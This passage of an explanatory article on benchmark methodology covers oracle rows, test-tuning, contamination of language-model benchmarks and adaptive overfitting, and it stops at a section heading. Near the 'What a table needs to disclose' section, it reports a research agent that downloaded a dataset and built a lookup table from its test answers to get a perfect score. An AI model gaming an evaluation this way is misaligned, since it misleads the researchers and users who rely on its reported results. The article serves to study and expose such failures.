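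Beating a helped baseline supports a method, but losing to one doesn't show that the method is worse. On CIFAR-100, three of the four helped baselines beat VarRatio on the similar images, but those rows don't show whether they would have won without help. VarRatio also lost there to the oldest detector in the comparison, which had no help. That detector uses only the network's confidence in its top class, has nothing to tune, and scored 78.06 against VarRatio's 76.54.

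Lee and Kang's results also suggest how much tuning on the test set helps. In a related detector with one constant, choosing that constant on the dataset used for scoring raised AUROC by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100, compared with choosing it on the other unfamiliar datasets. Choosing it on the single dataset that the benchmark sets aside for validation gave no measurable inflation. VarRatio's average lead over the strongest test-tuned baseline was 3.07 points on ImageNet and 1.37 on CIFAR-100. Tuning a baseline on the test set thus reduced VarRatio's lead but strengthened the claim that it is better. Tuning only the new method this way would increase its lead but weaken the claim, so readers can't tell how to interpret a lead unless the table shows which methods were tuned on the test set.

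### The share of the gap closed

Authors often turn the headroom into a percentage:

share of the gap closed = (method − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

In the invented table, the new method closes (72 − 70)/(74 − 70) = 50% of the gap to the test-tuned row and (72 − 70)/(99 − 70) ≈ 7% of the gap to the model trained on the test set. Both percentages describe the same 20 extra correct answers, so a reader can't interpret "closes half of the gap to the oracle" without knowing which oracle the paper used.

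When luck raises the oracle's score, the share of the gap closed comes out too small. If the test-tuned row reached 74% by luck alone, choosing better among the versions would not improve accuracy on new questions, but the table would still show half of the gap as open.

Random error matters more for the share than for the scores. Let s be the share, and let m, o and b be the errors in the scores of the method, the oracle and the baseline. For small errors,

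error in the share ≈ (m − s·o − (1 − s)·b) / (oracle − baseline)

If the method's score is one point too high, the share of the headroom it closes rises by 25 percentage points when the headroom is four points and by about 3.4 when it is 29. With independent errors of one point in all three scores, the 50% share has a standard error of about 31 percentage points, and the 7% share has one of about 5. In both cases the standard error is about two thirds of the share itself, so the larger headroom doesn't make the result more trustworthy. Most of that error comes from uncertainty in the two-point gain.

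A share can exceed 100% when the oracle row isn't a true upper bound for the method. On Colored MNIST, oracle-selected IRM beat ordinary training with honest selection by 18.2 points, and ordinary training on Li and colleagues' balanced data beat the same baseline by 19.2 points, so the share is 19.2/18.2, or about 105%. Chance can also push a share past 100% when the oracle is scored on different examples from those used to choose it, because its score can then come out low.

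The share of the gap that a method closes becomes meaningless when the gap is close to zero. In the DomainBed results for Office-Home, ordinary training scored 67.5% with honest selection and 67.1% with oracle selection, a gap of −0.4 points. A method that improved on the honest score by 0.2 points would have closed −50% of the gap.

Averaging the share of the oracle gap that a method closes can mislead when the gap is small on some datasets. Suppose a method gains 2 points on a dataset with a 20-point gap and 0.3 points on one with a 0.2-point gap. The shares are 10% and 150%, and their average is 80%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 2.3 out of 20.2, or 11%, which better reflects the overall result.

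Authors can avoid an oracle by dividing improvements by something else. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 18 machine learning research tasks, divides an improvement by the full theoretical range of the score, so the two-point gain in the invented table counts as 2%. This range has no noise and nobody can tune it, but it doesn't account for difficulty, so a rise from 50% to 52% counts the same as one from 97% to 99%.

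Zou and colleagues count any result below the baseline as zero, which introduces a different bias. A method with no true gain, measured with a standard error of one point, would average a gain of 0.4 points under this rule because negative errors become zero while positive errors still count. The two best agents in their comparison averaged 0.193 and 0.192.

Torossian and colleagues divide each model's error by the error of a model that always predicts the same value, which shows whether a method has learned anything. Some of their methods hadn't, and in the worst cases the error was five times that of the constant prediction.

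### Performance gap recovered

The best-known share of this kind in research on AI safety has its own name. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), working at OpenAI, introduced "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know what happens when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a weak model in place of the people:

1. They trained a small model on true labels for a task. This is the weak supervisor.
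2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, making mistakes along the way.
3. They trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels and measured its accuracy on test data.
4. They trained the same large model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the large model closes when trained on the weak supervisor's labels. If the weak supervisor gets 60%, the large model gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half.

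On language tasks with the largest difference between the two models, plain training recovered about 25% of the gap. Adding a term that reinforces the large model's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. For predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, plain training recovered only about 10%.

The strong ceiling looks like an oracle row, and the formula is the same as above, but it uses the true labels of training examples. Like a target-trained model, it doesn't overfit the test set, and better training could raise it.

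In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) questioned the usual ceiling, a large model trained only on true labels, on related grounds. They found that the weak supervisor and the large model had learned partly different things, and that some of the large model's improvement came from knowledge it picked up from its supervisor. A model trained only on true labels doesn't get that knowledge, so they argue that the achievable performance is higher than the ceiling. If they are right, a method reported to capture 80% of the achievable gain has captured less than that.

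### An oracle gap on MLE-bench

You can't tell from an oracle gap what caused it, and research agents are a good example. These are language models that write programs to train machine learning models, look at the results and try again. MLE-bench tests them on past contests from the website Kaggle, and an agent earns a medal if its submission would have won at least bronze.

An agent produces many candidate solutions and has to submit one. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an oracle experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the rate of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Researchers had also seen agents get worse when they ran for longer, and they interpreted both results as overfitting. In their view, the agents searched for solutions that did well on the validation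 data until the validation score no longer reflected real quality.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the problem was how the scores were produced. In the earlier systems, each agent split the data itself, wrote its own scoring code and reported its own result. A solution could score well because its validation examples happened to be easy. A bug could also give a solution a perfect score on any data, and no better solution could then replace it.

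Comparing solutions on separate validation sets is also noisier, because using the same questions cancels much of the luck in each score. If two solutions each have 72% accuracy and disagree on a tenth of the examples, scoring both on the same set halves the standard error of the difference without requiring more data.

The new agent, AIRA2, used a stricter procedure:

1. Before the search, the researchers divided the labelled data at random, once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every run used the same division.
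2. The agents saw labels only for the 80%. A separate program scored each solution on the search examples and returned nothing but the score.
3. At the end, the system submitted the solution that did best on the last 10%, which had played no part in the search.

To measure the effect, they also ran AIRA2 with the old kind of evaluation, in which agents split the data and report results themselves. Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 contests. The percentile rank is the agent's position on the contest leaderboard, where 100 is first place and 0 is last.

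| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank, new evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank, old evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Runs with a medal, new evaluation | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Runs with a medal, old evaluation | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

The new evaluation raised the agents' percentile rank by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, even though it held a fifth of the labelled data out of training. (The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4, which don't match its table.) Each rank has a standard error of about four points, so the difference is probably real. The agents stopped improving after 24 hours with the old evaluation but kept improving with the new one.

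The researchers then checked whether the agents had overfitted the search examples. If the agents had, choosing the final submission by its score on those examples should have given worse test results as the search went on. Test results kept improving, and choosing by score on the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. The researchers concluded that noise in the evaluation had caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised the data.

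An oracle that picked the best solution by test score still beat AIRA2 by about 4 percentile points at 24 hours, and by slightly less at 72. At 24 hours AIRA2 was 28 points short of first place. Choosing perfectly among its solutions would have gained about 4 of those points, and the rest would have required better solutions. A selection rule that doesn't use test scores may not be able to gain even those 4 points, because the oracle favors solutions that got lucky on the test set.

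The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than "noise, not overfitting". The new version differs from the old in four ways. It keeps the division of the data fixed, hides the labels, moves the scoring to a separate program and uses separate examples for the final choice. Comparing the two ways to make the final choice isolates only the last change, which mattered little. Any of the other three could account for most of the gain. For instance, a fixed division of the data wouldn't repair a bug in the scoring code that returns perfect scores.

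The test for memorisation has a similar weakness. AIRA2's agents had little to memorise because they couldn't see the search labels and received only one number per solution. Agents in the earlier systems could read the validation labels, so the finding that agents don't overfit hidden labels is weak evidence about them. Running the old system with only the data split fixed, then with only the labels hidden, would separate these explanations.

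Noise and overfitting are also less distinct than the conclusion implies. If an agent keeps a solution because it scored well on a validation set that happened to be easy, many statisticians would call that overfitting the validation data.

The results also don't show that the gap of 9 to 13 points found by Toledo and colleagues has gone away. That gap was in medals, while the remaining gap of 4 points is in percentile rank, and the two studies used different agents and language models. The new evaluation raised AIRA2's medal rate by a similar amount, 9 to 14 points, but that doesn't establish that the cause is the same. The medal rates for the old evaluation also fit a total of 101 runs, rather than the 90 expected from three runs on each of 30 contests, so some contests may count for more in that row than in the other. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still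 appear with more computing power.

### What a table needs to disclose

A reader needs to know whether developers used the test answers to fit the oracle's parameters, to choose one version, or to choose a version for each domain or question. The word "oracle" alone doesn't make this clear, and some papers use it for a model trained on the target domain without any use of the test set. A table should also state how many candidates the developers chose from and whether they scored the oracle on the same examples they used to choose it, because readers need both facts to estimate how much of the oracle's score is due to luck.

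The error measure used to choose the oracle also matters. Machlanski and colleagues point out that the best model can differ from one measure to the next. In their results, the oracle columns for average and individual effects can come from different models, and they found that a single estimator seldom did well on both. A reader who assumes that one model produced every number in an oracle row may therefore overestimate what any single model achieved.

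Oracle rows should look different from other rows and stay out of the ranking. Lee and Kang mark their four helped baselines with a star. In *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026) compare methods for learning short if-then rules, choosing the penalty strength by cross-validation. They put the idealised oracle versions of their methods in an appendix, where readers are unlikely to mistake them for the main results.

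Authors who report a share of the gap closed should also give the three scores used to calculate it and an interval for the share, preferably from repeated runs.

Researchers who use agents also have to check for unintended oracle rows. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried AIRA2 on a second benchmark, it beat the best published result on 11 of 20 tasks. They read all the code and found problems in 5 of the 11. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a lookup table from its test answers, which gave it a perfect score of 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. Without the audit, that result would have looked like an ordinary row with a very large gain.

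The labels in the invented table leave most of this out. Assuming the developers tried 30 settings, fuller ones would read:

| Short label | Label that a reader can interpret |
|---|---|
| New method, test-tuned | New method, parameters fitted to the training data; best of 30 random settings by test accuracy, chosen and scored on the same 1,000 questions; not ranked |
| Model trained on the test set | Same network as the new method, parameters fitted to the 1,000 test questions and answers until accuracy stopped rising; shows capacity to memorise, not expected accuracy; not ranked |

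## Test-tuned results presented as ordinary results

If the developers in the invented example had left the label "test-tuned" off their 74% row, it would look just like the validation-tuned rows above it. Readers would see a four-point lead over the 70% baseline, when a fair comparison gives two points. They would have no reason to suspect this from the table, because 74% is a plausible score.

When a test-tuned result isn't labelled, it goes into the ranking with the other results, and later papers copy it as the score to beat. Labelling it as an oracle reduces the harm, because readers know to discount it and authors can keep it out of the ranking. An unlabelled result misleads most when no other method in the table was tuned on the test set, since only one score is then inflated.

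Testing on more datasets doesn't remove this bias. Suppose two tools are equally good, and on each dataset one reports an honest score while the other reports the best test score of its K candidates. If each of the K + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, the second tool wins with probability K/(K + 1), which is 67% for two candidates and 91% for ten. With two candidates and 513 datasets, it would win about 342 to 171. Under a standard significance test, equally good tools would have less than one chance in a trillion of splitting the wins so unevenly. The lead would be systematic, but it would come entirely from the scoring. In practice the advantage is usually smaller, because a tool's candidates resemble each other more than they resemble a rival's model.

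### Choosing and reporting on the same data

Fregonara and colleagues list well-known projects that tune and report on the same labels. Several of them use ImageNet, whose organisers withhold the labels of the official test images, so researchers usually treat the 50,000 labelled validation images as the test set and report accuracy on those. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, scores the model on these images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version with the best score. It also saves the latest version, so a published score is test-tuned only if researchers report the best version's score. The code released with three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation images as the "test" set in its printed output.

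Their language examples use GLUE, whose tasks include RTE, MRPC and CoLA. GLUE's organisers also withhold the test labels and score submitted predictions on a server. Researchers tune on a labelled development set, which is ordinary validation data as long as the reported score comes from the server.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is therefore a weak example. Its developers tuned its settings on the development data, but the main GLUE results in their paper are server scores. RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 successor to BERT, is a better example. Its developers kept the checkpoint with the highest development accuracy and reported accuracy on the same examples, although they also gave server scores for combinations of several models.

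The harm depends heavily on dataset size. Suppose researchers choose among ten equally good versions, any two of which differ in correctness on 10% of the examples. By the formula used earlier, the best score would be about 0.15 points too high on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but about two points too high on the 277 development examples of RTE.

Organisers withhold test labels to prevent test-tuning. The ImageNet competition also limited each system to two test submissions a week. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, by dswalter, compares this limit to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. Researchers who report results on the validation images avoid the inconvenience of the test server but lose its protection against test-tuning.

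Withheld labels don't force researchers to test-tune, though. They can choose a model using held-out training data and score only that model on the validation images. Holding out 1% of ImageNet's training images would provide more than 10,000. Fregonara and colleagues suspect that people test-tune anyway because large models are expensive to train and because they assume that comparing one test-tuned model with another is reasonable.

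### An AutoML tool that won by peeking

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, describe a case in their own software. Orcetra is an AutoML tool, a program that picks and tunes a model for a user's table of data. It fits a fixed pool of standard models, then spends the remaining time on random variations, favouring the type of model that has done best so far. Zhang and Zhao compared it with two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets with a 60-second limit per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of them, against 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, with ties on the rest.

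Two faults in the comparison favoured Orcetra:

- It scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score. FLAML and AutoGluon chose their models using the training data and scored one model on the test data.
- It checked the clock only between candidates, so a slow one could run far past the limit. Orcetra used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Four datasets also ran at once on the same machine. The rivals coped by trying fewer models, while Orcetra simply took longer.

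Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on a random sample of 143 datasets. Orcetra now set aside a fifth of its training data to choose a model, refitted that model on all the training data, and scored it once on the test data. A separate program enforced the deadline, and every tool got the same number of processor cores.

| Share of 143 datasets won | Original procedure | Corrected procedure |
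|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| AutoGluon | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| FLAML | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| Ties | 9.8% | 10.5% |

After the correction, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, and it beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost on 62. Either result could easily be due to chance.

To find out how much of the fall came from test-tuning, they recorded each candidate's test score during the corrected searches without letting it affect the search. They could then calculate Orcetra's results on 104 datasets under different rules, with the rivals' scores unchanged.

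| How Orcetra's reported score was obtained | Datasets won by Orcetra |
|---|---|
| Best test score among models fitted to 64% of the data | 37.5% |
| Test score of the model chosen on validation data, fitted to the same 64% | 32.7% |
| The same chosen model, refitted to 80% of the data | 40.4% |

The first two rows differ only in how the model was chosen, so test-tuning accounts for the 4.8-percentage-point gap between them. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining 20 points of the fall to unequal computing time. The corrected procedure, in the third row, did better than the test-tuned one because refitting on more data helped more than tuning on the test set.

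The 4.8-point gap is a difference of only five datasets (39 wins against 34), with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 11 points. Test-tuning may also have helped more in the original run. The corrected searches tried a median of 16 candidates, whereas an earlier 30-second sweep tried 48. The test-tuned row also left out most of the fixed pool of models, which the original procedure included when picking the best score.

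Zhang and Zhao subtracted the 4.8 points and attributed the remaining share to computing time, but another of their results doesn't fit that explanation well. In a separate comparison with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML took almost the same median time, 30.0 and 31.3 seconds, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets. Unequal time can't easily explain that margin, although some of Orcetra's runs went well over the limit. The paper, dated 10 August 2026, has placeholders for three figures because the corrected run was still in progress, so the numbers may change.

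The paper measures score inflation more directly. On the classification datasets, the best test score was on average 0.27 accuracy points higher than the test score of the validation-chosen model. The bound σ√(2 ln K) had predicted up to 1.30 points, about five times as much. Zhang and Zhao attribute the difference mainly to scoring all the models on the same test rows, which cancels much of the luck. Part of the difference is also a matter of definition, because the bound limits how far the best score exceeds the true accuracy of equally good candidates, while they measured how far it exceeded the score of a model that validation had already picked as good.

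The average inflation of 0.27 points was larger than Orcetra's median lead over its better rival in the original comparison, which was 0.10 points. On two thirds of the datasets the inflation was zero, because the model chosen on validation data also had the best test score. On the remaining third it averaged about 0.8 points, with a maximum of 3.25. A win on a dataset counts the same whatever its margin, so a small bias can change many wins when the competitors are close.

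### Deliberate test-tuning on drug-property leaderboards

The Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC), a public collection of datasets for drug research, runs 22 leaderboards for predicting a molecule's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET) in the body. Anyone can download the test sets with their answers, and entrants report their own scores.

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tested how far an entrant could climb the rankings by tuning on the test answers. Several of them work at Receptor.AI, a company that develops ADMET models. They used the company's in-house model, which combines many decision trees, and tuned it in two stages, first choosing which descriptions of a molecule to give it and then choosing its hyperparameters. The properly tuned version used cross-validation on the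 training data at both stages, and the deliberately overfitted version used the test data.

The honest version reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards. The test-tuned version did so on 10, with five first places, three second places and two third places. The table below shows some of the results. Higher scores are better on all of these leaderboards.

| Property predicted | Measure | Honest score (rank) | Test-tuned score (rank) |
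|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown by liver microsomes | Spearman correlation | 0.554 (14th) | 0.631 (1st) |
| Ability to cause mutations | AUROC | 0.842 (10th) | 0.872 (1st) |
| Liver injury | AUROC | 0.860 (16th) | 0.942 (2nd) |
| Bioavailability | AUROC | 0.674 (21st) | 0.715 (21st) |
| Volume of distribution | Spearman correlation | 0.495 (11th) | 0.491 (13th) |

In the last row, the test-tuned model scored slightly worse than the honest one on four leaderboards. This couldn't have happened if the researchers had kept the highest test score from a pool that included the honest model. They may instead have run cross-validation within the test set, which would favour settings that suit the test molecules without guaranteeing the best final score. Someone determined to cheat could therefore have scored higher than the experiment suggests.

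The honest version's results also depend slightly on the test set. Koleiev and colleagues report its best rank across three versions (untuned, after the first stage, and after both stages). On the blood–brain barrier leaderboard, it ranked second after the first stage but fell sharply after the second stage, and they count the second-place rank. They also skipped the second stage on leaderboards where the model already ranked at the top. Both choices depend on test scores, so a strictly honest count might be one top-three place instead of two.

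Even with test-tuning, the company's model didn't match the strongest entries. One of these, MapLight, ranked in the top three on 17 leaderboards using the same set of molecular descriptions for all of them, which is hard to achieve by tuning to each test set separately.

The audit also found accidental test-tuning in two real entries by the same developer. Before tuning, the code for GradientBoost and XGBoost called a function that randomly re-split the whole dataset, so some of the official test molecules ended up in the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the call and rescored the models, GradientBoost fell from first to third on one leaderboard, and XGBoost fell from second to eighth on another. Readers could have found the error only by checking the code, because the developer had used a validation set as the rules require.

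Koleiev and colleagues recommend that TDC hide its test answers, give each version of the data an identifier and ask entrants to submit models instead of scores. The ImageNet and GLUE examples suggest that hiding the answers is not enough, because researchers may report results on another labelled set if one is available and easier to use.

### Contamination: training on the test set without saying so

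Contamination means that test examples, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It amounts to undisclosed training on the test set, but it is often accidental and may affect only some of the test questions. The inflation in the score can therefore be small and hard to distinguish from real improvement.

Older benchmarks have this problem too. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues) reports that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 have duplicates in its training set. Removing the duplicates lowered the performance of some models by as much as 14% of its original value. The risk is much greater for language models, because developers train them on vast amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions and discussions of the answers.

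The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for test examples. This requires access to the training data, and exact matching misses examples that someone has rewritten. The TDC audit found such a failure in MiniMol, a neural network that ranked first on seven of the leaderboards. Its developers had trained it on about six million molecules after removing any whose standard text code matched a test molecule. But one molecule can have several codes, depending on whether they include the arrangement of its atoms in space. The drug danazol was in the test data with that information and in the training data without it, so the filter missed it. Koleiev and colleagues applied the same filter and found that many identical or very similar molecules remained. They didn't measure how much this had raised MiniMol's scores.

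The official data can also contain copies. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and validation data of that drug-discovery benchmark. *ToxLens* (2026), a paper on predicting toxicity, reports six molecules shared between the development and test sets of a TDC heart-risk task, so it treats its result on that task only as a check that the procedure runs. Such overlap affects every model on the leaderboard, even those whose developers followed all the rules. An audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets, covered in Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards*, found that data problems like these can change which algorithms appear to work best.

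People without access to the training data have to look for evidence in the model's behaviour. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two ways to do this. SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 software problems whose leaderboard Xu and colleagues analysed. Each problem comes from a public software project where a programmer has already published a fix, called the reference patch. The model gets the problem description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. Developers often train models on these public projects.

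OpenAI first noticed the problem because of faulty tests. It audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions. A model that passes such a test has probably seen the fix or made a lucky guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

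This evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the model had seen the test answers. In one of the 31 cases, the tests required a new option that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the option had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. That information is in the public release notes, and an experienced programmer might also know it.

OpenAI then looked for memorised answers directly. For each of the 500 problems, it gave GPT-5 the description, the reference patch and the tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns to draw out details of the problem. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the details in its questions, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models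 reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number, and included the line numbers of the change.

The test has several limits:

- It shows that a model saw some of the problems, but not how much its score rose as a result. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but gives neither the share of contaminated problems nor an adjusted score.
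- A model that doesn't recite a patch may still have learned from it. Failing to find contamination is therefore weak evidence that there is none.
- OpenAI chose models that do not reason at length before answering, so the results may not carry over to the reasoning models at the top of the leaderboard.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the best result had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Some of the tests reject correct solutions, which lowers scores, while contamination raises them. If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems without contamination, the highest uncontaminated score would be about 84%, so the best models were already near that limit.

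OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that advice, estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. The best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the best model failed only broken tasks, it must have passed about a third of them. Some of those passes may be legitimate, because tasks also count as broken if their tests are too lenient to catch an incomplete solution.

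In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay on benchmarks, Moritz Hardt suggests a different way to deal with contamination. He compares a contaminated model to a worse student who "crammed better for the test". Since nobody can remove the earlier preparation, he proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before scoring it. This helps if the advantage comes from practice on similar questions, but it probably wouldn't cancel an advantage from memorised answers to the test questions unless the extra training included those questions too.

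### Is test-tuning ever acceptable?

Fregonara and colleagues cite Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) for the view, which they call extreme, that test-tuning can count as academic fraud. Hardt's essay is milder and doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct.

Other critics treat the practice as a serious fault. Fleuret's course slides, *Proper evaluation protocols*, rank forms of "cheating" from bad to worse, with excessive hyperparameter tuning near the mild end and choosing a lucky random seed as the worst. Beckham's *paper thoughts* (2024) reviews a list of questionable research practices that includes going back to tune a model after seeing its test score. Critics object that a hyperparameter, like a parameter, is chosen to fit data, so choosing it on the test set is a form of training on the test set.

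Defenders reply that test-tuning differs in degree from training on the test set. Researchers usually try only a handful of settings, and each affects the whole model, so they can't use them to store the answers to individual questions. Fregonara and colleagues consider test-tuning tolerable when authors disclose it and apply it to every model in the comparison. They are partly concerned that researchers who follow the rules will find it hard to publish, because a new method tuned on validation data may look worse than an older one with a published test-tuned score.

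Part of the disagreement is about what benchmark scores are for. Hardt's essay argues that rankings carry over well from one dataset to another but scores do not, so rankings are the main scientific product of a benchmark. If so, adding the same small amount to every score does little harm. But people also use the scores themselves. For example, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track the capabilities covered by its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing serious risks from its models. For that purpose, an inflated score is wrong even if every competitor's score is inflated equally.

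Ensuring that every method in a comparison is tuned on the test set is also harder than it sounds. The systems compared with Orcetra were not tuned on test data, so the comparison was unfair even though nobody had intended to cheat. A single method tuned without test data is enough to make a comparison unfair, and that method is the one put at a disadvantage. Readers can't tell from a results table whether every method was test-tuned, and the GradientBoost case shows that even developers may not know that they have tuned on test data.

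Researchers can often tune on data set aside from the training set with little loss in performance. Orcetra's corrected procedure won on more datasets than the test-tuned one, because it could refit the chosen model on the data it had set aside. For ImageNet, a small part of the training set is enough to choose a model. Setting data aside hurts performance most on small datasets such as RTE, which has a few thousand examples. Researchers therefore have the best excuse for test-tuning on small datasets, but test-tuning also inflates scores the most there.

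Authors who test-tune can record the validation score and the test score of every candidate in the same search, as Zhang and Zhao did. This takes about one extra prediction per candidate. Authors can then publish the test-tuned and validation-tuned results side by side, along with the number of candidates they tried, so that readers can compare the method fairly with either kind of published result.

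## How far repeated use of one test set can mislead in theory

The formulas for the best of several scores hold only if researchers choose all their candidates before they see any test score. In practice, a team that sees a design score well usually builds its next model on that design, and other teams copy from whichever published model did best. Later models then depend on the test set through the earlier scores, even if nobody has looked at a test question. The resulting inflation of test scores is called adaptive overfitting. In the worst case, it grows much faster than the inflation from picking the best of a set of candidates chosen in advance.

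### Fixed models and adaptive models

If researchers fix a single model in advance, the chance that its score on n examples misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). If they fix k models in advance, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n))

If k models are fixed before anyone sees the test set, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound limit the gap between test accuracy and true accuracy for all of them at once. With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. It grows only with √(log k / n), where n is the number of test examples, so one test set can evaluate a very large number of fixed models.

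The argument fails for a model that depends on earlier scores, because the test questions are no longer a random sample independent of that model. In the worst adaptive case, the error grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so a test set can become useless once k approaches n.

### A majority vote of random guessers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simple construction that reaches this worst case without any skill at the task or access to the questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 100 programs answer them by flipping coins.

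1. Score all 100 programs. They get 500 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8.
2. Reverse every answer of each program that scored below half. A program with 484 right answers then has 516. The average distance of a normally distributed score from its mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so after this step the programs average about 512.6 right answers, or 51.26%.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the 100 programs. The number of correct votes on a question now averages 51.26, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right when this number exceeds 50, which happens about 60% of the time.

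The vote therefore scores about 60% on the test. On new questions, every program still guesses at random, whether or not its answers were reversed, so the vote scores 50%.

When k is much smaller than n, the excess is about √(k/n)/π. The table compares the vote with submitting the best guesser's answers, again on 1,000 questions.

| Guessers (k) | Average score of the best guesser | Average score of the majority vote |
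|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 69.3% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% |

The attack needs only one adaptive step, because only the vote depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt discard the programs that score below half instead of reversing them, which leaves about 50 voters and gives a score of about 57%. Rounding the published scores stops the attack only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. At the time, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. It relied mainly on limiting how often people could submit, and it decided the winners on separate data.

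Researchers can produce the same effect without intending to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The test score was inflated because checking each variable against the test set, which looks like good practice, selected variables that, once given the right sign, matched the test labels slightly better than chance.

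### A test set behind a gatekeeper

Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the test set only through a program, which handles each model as follows:

1. It compares the model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, give or take some random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted the training data.
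3. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no answer depends noticeably on any single test example, so the analyst can't gradually pick up information about individual labels, as they could with the majority vote. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing the people in it.

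With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy until the budget runs out. The number of models can be exponential in n, as long as the number that overfit the training data grows more slowly than n².

The proof's constants are far too large for practical use. The formula requires about 5.5 million test examples to give answers within five points for 100 models, with 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted model. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use. In their noise experiment, they ran the program with much looser settings on 10,000 test examples. Its answers were off by up to about four points, and the analyst no longer overfitted the test set.

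Adding noise to the scores also helps when an organiser has to report one for every model. According to Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, it lowers the worst-case error for k models and n test examples from √(k/n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n, so the same test set can serve quadratically more models. However, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can give accurate scores for more than about n² adaptively chosen models.

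### The Ladder

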